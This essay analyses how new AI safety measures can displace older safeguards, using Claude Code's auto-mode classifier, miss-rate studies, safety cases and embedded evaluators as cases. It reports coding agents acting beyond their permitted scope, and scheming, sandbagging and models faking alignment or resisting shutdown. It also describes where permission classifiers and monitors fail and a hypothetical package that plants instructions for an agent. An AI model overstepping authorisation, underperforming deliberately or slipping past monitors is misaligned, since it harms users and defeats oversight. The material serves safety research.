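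The calculation leaves out the value of using the system. In the example with 80% more use, harm stays about the same as before the measure, but people may get 80% more work done. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the work is worth and whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the safeguards. Because of that cost, dropping a safeguard can be reasonable even if risk rises, as it was for the firm managing its own accounts.

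Treating d as a fixed number is another simplification, because in practice it depends on how good people think the measure is. Developers who believe that m is 0.05 would conclude from the table that they could drop safeguards with a miss rate of 10% at no risk. If m is really 0.3, doing so would triple the harm. Since the formula doesn't correct a wrong estimate of m, a team that uses it with too much confidence might drop more safeguards than a team that never used it.

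Finally, a safeguard may provide information as well as stop harmful attempts. A person who reviews an agent's actions may notice that the measure has stopped working, or see a new kind of mistake before it does serious damage. If developers drop the review, they lose this information and may take longer to discover that m has risen.

### Claude Code's automatic check

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and makes most of these decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks any actions that look dangerous or unauthorised. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

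Anthropic first offered the classifier mainly to people who had switched off the approval prompts. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the classifier as a safer alternative to skipping all permissions and still recommended using it in isolated environments. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

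Five months later, Anthropic made the classifier the default replacement for the prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. For these sessions, d is close to 1 by design, but not exactly 1, because a few prompts remain. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they appear, for example, when an agent tries to delete certain critical directories or use a tool that the user has marked "ask".

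The argument for the switch is that the permission prompts were working badly. Users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught 143 of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 937.

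Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, s is 0.86 and m is 0.11. Because m is smaller than s, the risk would fall to about an eighth of its former level even if the measure completely displaced the safeguards.

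Keeping the prompts as well would have helped little, and users would have had to go on answering every one. If the prompts and the classifier had failed independently, together they would have missed 0.86 × 0.11, or about 9.5%, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. The table shows that they missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

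In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. People may be more careful with their own files, but they would have to be much more careful to change the result, because replacing the prompts does harm only if users catch more than 89% of dangerous commands.

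### Which reviewers lose protection

Some users may be that careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether everyone catches about one in seven or most people catch almost nothing and a few catch nearly everything. Suppose nine users in ten catch 5% of dangerous commands and the tenth catches 95%. On average they catch 14%, close to the study's result. Replacing the prompts would then greatly lower the total risk but more than double it for the careful tenth, whose miss rate would rise from 5% to 11%. Anthropic made the same point in March when it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

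The table shows what the classifier is worth to different reviewers, assuming that it misses 11% of dangerous commands and that failures are independent.

| Reviewer | Prompts only | Classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 95%, as testers did after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 11% | 10.5% |
| Misses 86%, the average tester | 86% | 11% | 9.5% |
| Misses 40%, as in Yan's study | 40% | 11% | 4.4% |
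| Misses 5%, invented | 5% | 11% | 0.6% |

The rate in the third row comes from people who judged very different actions, so the row only shows how much more valuable a second check becomes when the person pays attention. A reviewer who misses 5% removes 95% of the remaining harm, while the average tester removes about a seventh of it.

Even among developers who are careful about other things, few may review their agents' actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Surprisingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their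 own habits, and approving one harmless type of action without much thought is a sensible way to save attention. Still, the results suggest that a manager cannot assume that a developer who reviews code thoroughly also reads approval prompts.

Asking people fewer questions may not make them more attentive either. The testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that asking less often would help. But in one group in Yan's study, a model first cleared the actions it considered safe, so people answered ten questions instead of 18. They still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly more than the group that answered all 18. Both groups answered few questions compared with a day of coding, so the two results do not contradict each other.

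### Miss rates from 6% to 81%

The classifier's miss rate is as uncertain as that of the people it replaces. Anthropic reported in March that an earlier version missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The same version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

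*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, found a far higher miss rate. The agent received 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up somebody's old jobs on a shared computing cluster. The cluster held jobs the user was entitled to cancel alongside very similar ones that belonged to other people or projects. Of the 253 attempted actions that would change something, 142 affected at least one item outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

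In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 requests with newer products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted set (54%). The equivalent checks in two competing products missed 93% and 80% of such actions by their own agents.

| Test | Harmful or unpermitted actions | Missed | Where the actions came from |
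|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | generated for the test |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | clearly dangerous commands planted by a vendor |
| Anthropic, real cases | 52 | 17% | actions that employees refused or someone flagged later |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% | an agent's response to ambiguous requests |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% | an agent's response to ambiguous requests |

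Ji and colleagues say that their rate is not directly comparable with the 17% because they designed their requests to be hard, so the table does not show a dispute about one number. The false alarm rates support their caution. The classifier blocked 20% of permitted actions in their test but only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so their requests made both kinds of error much more common.

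The tests also differ in what counts as a bad action. A vendor's planted command was obviously dangerous. In the ambiguous requests, an action was wrong if it touched anything outside a set the researchers had fixed in advance, and the classifier often could not know what was in that set. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 wrong actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When they added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the misses by Claude Code's classifier fell from 16 of 24 to 2. The 81% and 54% therefore partly measure how well a classifier can guess what a user forgot to mention. This is a real weakness, because users do forget such things, but it is different from failing to recognise a dangerous command.

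Even the two tests with the same requests are hard to compare. Ji and colleagues counted every action that changed something, while Yang and colleagues counted only those submitted to the classifier. The products had also changed between the tests, and an agent that chooses better actions gives its classifier a different set of actions to judge. With so few cases, chance also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the original 24 actions twice, the classifier missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

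The set of 52 real cases includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody noticed afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. The set also cannot show how often people miss harmful actions, since some cases are in it because an employee caught them.

To choose between the prompts and the classifier, we need the miss rates of both on the same actions. Of these tests, only the one with paid testers provides them, and only for obvious dangers. The classifier's 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests is slightly lower than the testers' 86%, but this doesn't show that it does better than a person on such requests, because the testers never saw any. A user who knows which jobs are their own might easily refuse to cancel a colleague's, but might not look if they trust the agent to have checked.

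How much this matters depends on the mix of harmful actions in real use. If a tenth of them resemble the ambiguous cases and the rest resemble the planted commands, the classifier misses about 18% overall. If half resemble the ambiguous cases, it misses about 46%. The testers would still do worse than the classifier on average in both cases, but a moderately attentive person might not.

### Longer sessions and fewer barriers

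Auto mode also changes how people use the agent. They can leave it running for hours, and among business customers that have adopted the mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though they may have been more productive to begin with. If harmful attempts also rose by 25%, the replacement would still easily pass the test on the figures from the paid testers, because the exposure factor would have to reach 7.8 to cancel the benefit. The margin could be very thin on ambiguous requests. If people missed 86% of those and the classifier missed 81%, a 7% increase in harmful attempts would be enough to cancel the benefit.

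Data from real sessions avoids some of this guesswork because it reflects what agents actually attempt. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the switch, but the improvement is less than threefold, whereas the testers' results would predict nearly eightfold if both kinds of session contained the same attempts. The attempts probably differed, since users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

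Many users were already bypassing some or all of the permission prompts. In June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. For these users the classifier can restore a check, because auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any program to run. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode partly because tiresome prompts were pushing engineers towards skipping checks entirely. In such cases people use a less demanding safeguard where they would not use a more demanding one, which is the reverse of displacement.

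The prompts were weak, so most users lose little protection without them. The same test has a different result for a strong safeguard, such as the isolated environments that Anthropic originally recommended. Suppose isolation prevents 95% of the harm that an agent would otherwise do, and the classifier misses 11% of harmful actions. If the two fail independently, adding the classifier increases total harm once more than 43% of the teams that isolate their agents stop doing so. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a figure for how many teams have stopped. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

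After the announcement, Willison wanted more isolation, with a practical way to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. He wanted this because he imagined a malicious software package with instructions for an agent to download some files before running its tests. A classifier would be unlikely to block such an ordinary request.

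## Keeping other safeguards in place

Willison wanted isolation as well as the classifier. How to persuade a team to keep both depends on why it might drop one. A team that overrates the classifier needs better evidence, and most proposals address this problem. A company whose customers bear the losses needs a reason to care about those losses, and close competitors need a rule that applies to all of them.

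### Plain statements and outside checks

Guest and colleagues want developers to say plainly when a method reduces the risk from current systems but may not do so for more capable ones. Funders can also expect researchers to list the hazards they have addressed and say which ones the method should still handle as systems improve. For an impact measure, researchers might say that it reduced damage in game worlds but that nobody has tried it on an agent that can build other agents.

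Warning people about a measure's limits takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it keeps them careful. Turner published his doubts about whitelisting together with the method, and Demski still worried about the confident sentence beside them. A developer can also set aside its own warning. Anthropic did this when it made Claude Code's classifier the default, although by then it had compared the classifier with paid testers.

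Developers have an incentive to present their own measures favourably, so Guest and colleagues recommend that external auditors assess high-risk systems. Auditors bring another perspective and gain less from concluding that a system is safe. To counter safety-washing, governments could commission experts to judge claims about alignment research and publish the results. Guest and colleagues add that these experts should praise work that really helps, even when it comes from a company they otherwise criticise, so that developers still gain from doing it.

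### The power to withdraw

Audits will miss some mistakes, so Guest and colleagues also want developers to remain able to change or end a deployment. A developer can do this by running the model on its own computers and giving users access over the internet. OpenAI was able to begin withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within three days because it controlled the model people were using.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can no longer fully withdraw it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that websites can take a model down but cannot reach the copies that people have already saved. However, keeping the weights private prevents researchers and poorer organisations from studying and adapting the model, and stops users from running it on their own devices to keep their data private.

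The power to withdraw a system helps only if someone notices the problem and is willing to act, and it cannot undo harm already done. It may also encourage developers to release systems early, a risk similar to the one Bhatia and Neuman see in automatic rollback.

None of this removes the dangerous valley, which does not depend on anyone's mistake. To address it, Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block deployments that pose more risk than society will accept. They also suggest strong security around model weights, to limit how many people can decide alone to deploy a dangerous system. Licensing addresses cost-shifting, and also rivalry if it covers all competitors. However, it requires a regulator with enough expertise to judge the systems, and it delays some useful products. Existing laws mostly require less. Bengio and colleagues report that the European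 Union's AI Act and a Californian law require developers to disclose information about their safety practices, and that it is too early to tell how much this changes those practices.

### Making reliance explicit

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. This can expose displacement before it happens, because a manager who wants to remove a safeguard can look up which claims depend on it.

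*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report ways around these protections, and makes daily fixes. The safety case's main claim is that, with these safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. Its smaller claims include that the tests, if anything, underestimate the safeguards, that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month, and that the safeguards will stay in place while the assistant is in use.

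The developer measures the safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down. A red team tries to get harmful requests answered and records how long this takes. The developer doesn't ban the red team's accounts during these trials, but whenever a ban would have occurred, it adds the time a separate team needed to get around one to the red team's total. This lets the developer estimate how much delay the bans add.

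Suppose a harmful project takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant, filters and refusals add 30 days, and bans add another 40. The project then takes 100 days, or 60 without the bans. If 10% of the people who attempt it would keep going for 100 days and 40% would keep going for 60 days, dropping the bans would quadruple the number who finish. A manager who saw only that the filters were working well would not know about this increase.

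Testing continues after release. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assume that all the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within a month would act in time. A month would be too long for a harm that a user could cause in a few days. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that overly cautious tests could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

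The example safety case has its weakest evidence on the question that matters most for displacement, which is whether the other safeguards will stay in place. It relies on the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. But the obvious person to remove a safeguard is a manager inside the company who wants to save money. That manager could learn from the safety case what the safeguard was for, but someone else would need the power to refuse its removal.

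### What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case

A developer can also make honest mistakes in its own safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind had reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

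DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and supported this with a short paragraph and no worked examples. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change that had passed the ordinary checks caused the harm.

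These cases weaken the assumption but don't quite refute it. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as their threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's wider safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, reserves the term for incidents that significantly harm humanity, which arguably excludes the CrowdStrike failure as well. But DeepMind did not define the term in the safety case, which was one of the reviewers' complaints.

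Other gaps concerned the people and tools around the model. DeepMind applied its argument to "internal deployment" without making clear whether this included all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or what oversight there would be. The reviewers thought the argument relied too much on human overseers, who trust machines too readily, grow tired of alerts and may face more output than they can read. They also described how staff who depend too heavily on AI could let a company's defences weaken, leaving openings for a later, more dangerous model. Tests of the current model would not detect this displacement.

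The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The company had itself identified several weaknesses, including some in human oversight, but had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable.

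The review took six people about one day a week for three months, with little help from DeepMind. That is a small effort for a large company, but three months is slow for one that releases a model every few months. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find flaws in a safety argument, but not that they can stop a company from dropping a safeguard. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy. Reviews may at least change what a company claims in public. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and expected the company to revise the published version.

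### Layers that fail in different ways

When a company cannot use every safeguard, it matters which ones would fail together. Dung and Mai found the most overlap in failure modes among the methods easiest to add to current systems: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, a model pretends to share its developers' aims, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

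Representation engineering and debate complement each other much better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The table shows how many of the seven conditions would defeat both methods in a pair.

| Pair of methods | Shared ways to fail |
|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | 6 of 7 |
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 of 7 |
| Human feedback and debate | 4 of 7 |
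| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 of 7 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 of 7 |

The counts are rough because some entries in Dung and Mai's summary table don't match their text. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice. The methods that share the fewest weaknesses with current ones would probably make systems much less capable, so Dung and Mai doubt that companies would adopt them without public funding.

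Every method in the table fails if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Impact measures were not among the seven methods, but a penalty applied during training would probably share this weakness, as Turner's later note on whitelisting suggests. A gate in separate software does not depend on what the model has learned. A developer that already uses human feedback and an impact penalty would therefore lose more protection by dropping the gate than the number of layers suggests.

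A less accurate safeguard can be the better one to keep if its failures overlap less with the main safeguard's. Suppose a developer's main safeguard misses 10% of harmful actions and the developer can keep only one other. If the second safeguard also misses 10%, but fails in half of the cases the main one misses, 5% of harmful actions get past both. If it instead misses 30%, independently of the main one, only 3% do. Dung and Mai also recommend holding some methods in reserve, to use if a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious.

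Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that layers of flawed safeguards can protect much better than any single one. They warn, however, that layering may do less against harms from widespread use across society, and they are much less certain how well the layers work outside the laboratory. Developers differ widely in what they disclose, and stronger safeguards can make a system less useful. There were few outside checks on whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, and no standard audits. One study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly.

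### Evaluators inside the companies

Since that assessment appeared in February 2026, two leading companies have begun to let evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research set out the reasons for doing so in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Tests of the finished model come too late to catch harm from a company's own use of it during development, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. An evaluator with access to those controls could notice a missing safeguard that outsiders would rarely see.

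Of the two, Anthropic went further. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

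OpenAI described narrower arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce described a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

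Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors. Altman made the promise in response to a similar one by Anthropic, so competition can add safeguards as well as remove them.

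These arrangements mainly help prevent overrating a safeguard, although the prospect of a critical report may also deter a company that would knowingly drop one. It is too early to know whether they work, since both short pilots were still under way in early December 2026. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. There were still no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

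Evaluators could also create the false sense of security they are meant to prevent. Employees might check less because someone else is checking, as in Sagan's account of shirking, and the public might mistake a six-week visit for approval of the whole company. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may explain publicly what limited its work, which should make the public's mistake less likely.

### No credit before a relevant test

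A developer also needs a rule for how far to rely on a new measure. One strict rule is not to rely on it at all until someone has tested it in the situations that matter. The developer installs the measure straight away but makes every decision about release, access and other safeguards as if it caught nothing. In the formula for weighing a measure against the safeguards it displaces, this means setting the miss rate, m, to 1.

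Suppose the existing safeguards let through 100 of 1,000 harmful attempts a year, and the developers believe that the new measure would stop 80 of those. Under the rule, they still plan for 100 successful attempts, even though they hope for only 20. If the measure turns out to be useless, they are no worse off than before. If they had dropped the other safeguards because they trusted the new one, all 1,000 attempts would have succeeded.

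A relevant test uses a system as capable as the one the developer plans to release, gives it the same tools and access, and covers severe actions as well as common ones. The test must also be hard enough that a broken measure would probably fail. For AUP, this means giving the agent the means to build a second agent. If the measure passes, the developer can rely on it only as far as the result supports, and a much more capable model needs a new test. Clymer and colleagues use a milder version of this idea, in which they count a safeguard from the start but deliberately underestimate its effectiveness.

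Keeping other safeguards in place until a new measure has been properly tested is wasteful if the measure works. If the test takes a year, the developer pays for a year of safeguards it may not need. For very rare catastrophes there may be no adequate test, so the measure could never fully replace other safeguards, and companies would have less reason to develop it. A compromise is to decide separately for each kind of action, so that a measure with a good record on routine payments can replace some of the review of those payments but no other safeguards.

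The rule also doesn't help when nobody is mistaken, as with the travel company and the two rivals, whose measures would have passed any test.

### When to remove a safeguard

Keeping every old safeguard takes money and attention, and people may go on trusting one that has stopped working. Uber seldom checked its driver cameras, and Claude Code users routinely approved its permission prompts, so anyone who counted either safeguard as a full layer of protection would have felt safer than they were.

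Removing some checks can make the others work better. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month and a reviewer has 100 hours to read them. At six minutes each, the reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones. If software instead approves the 800 that look least risky, the reviewer can spend half an hour on each of the other 200 and catch 80% of the harmful ones among them. If those 200 include nine-tenths of all the harmful requests, the reviewer stops 72% of the total. But if they include only a third, the reviewer stops about 27%, which is less than before, so the developer has to check a sample of the 800 to estimate how many harmful requests the software approves.

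Removing an old safeguard is justified if the remaining ones keep the risk acceptable, or if the benefit outweighs the added risk for the people who would bear it. To show this, the developer should test the old and new safeguards on the same harmful actions and look closely at those that only the old one caught. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, there were very few of these, which is a good argument for switching to the classifier unless such cases are unusually severe. Someone who does not gain from a faster release should make the final decision.

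A developer can also remove the safeguard from a small part of the product first and plant harmless test actions there to see how many get through, because waiting for accidents would take too long. If the safeguard also provided information, occasional spot checks can replace some of it. If nobody has time to operate a safeguard properly, the developer should either pay for it or take it out of the safety case, and then work out whether the system is still safe enough to run.
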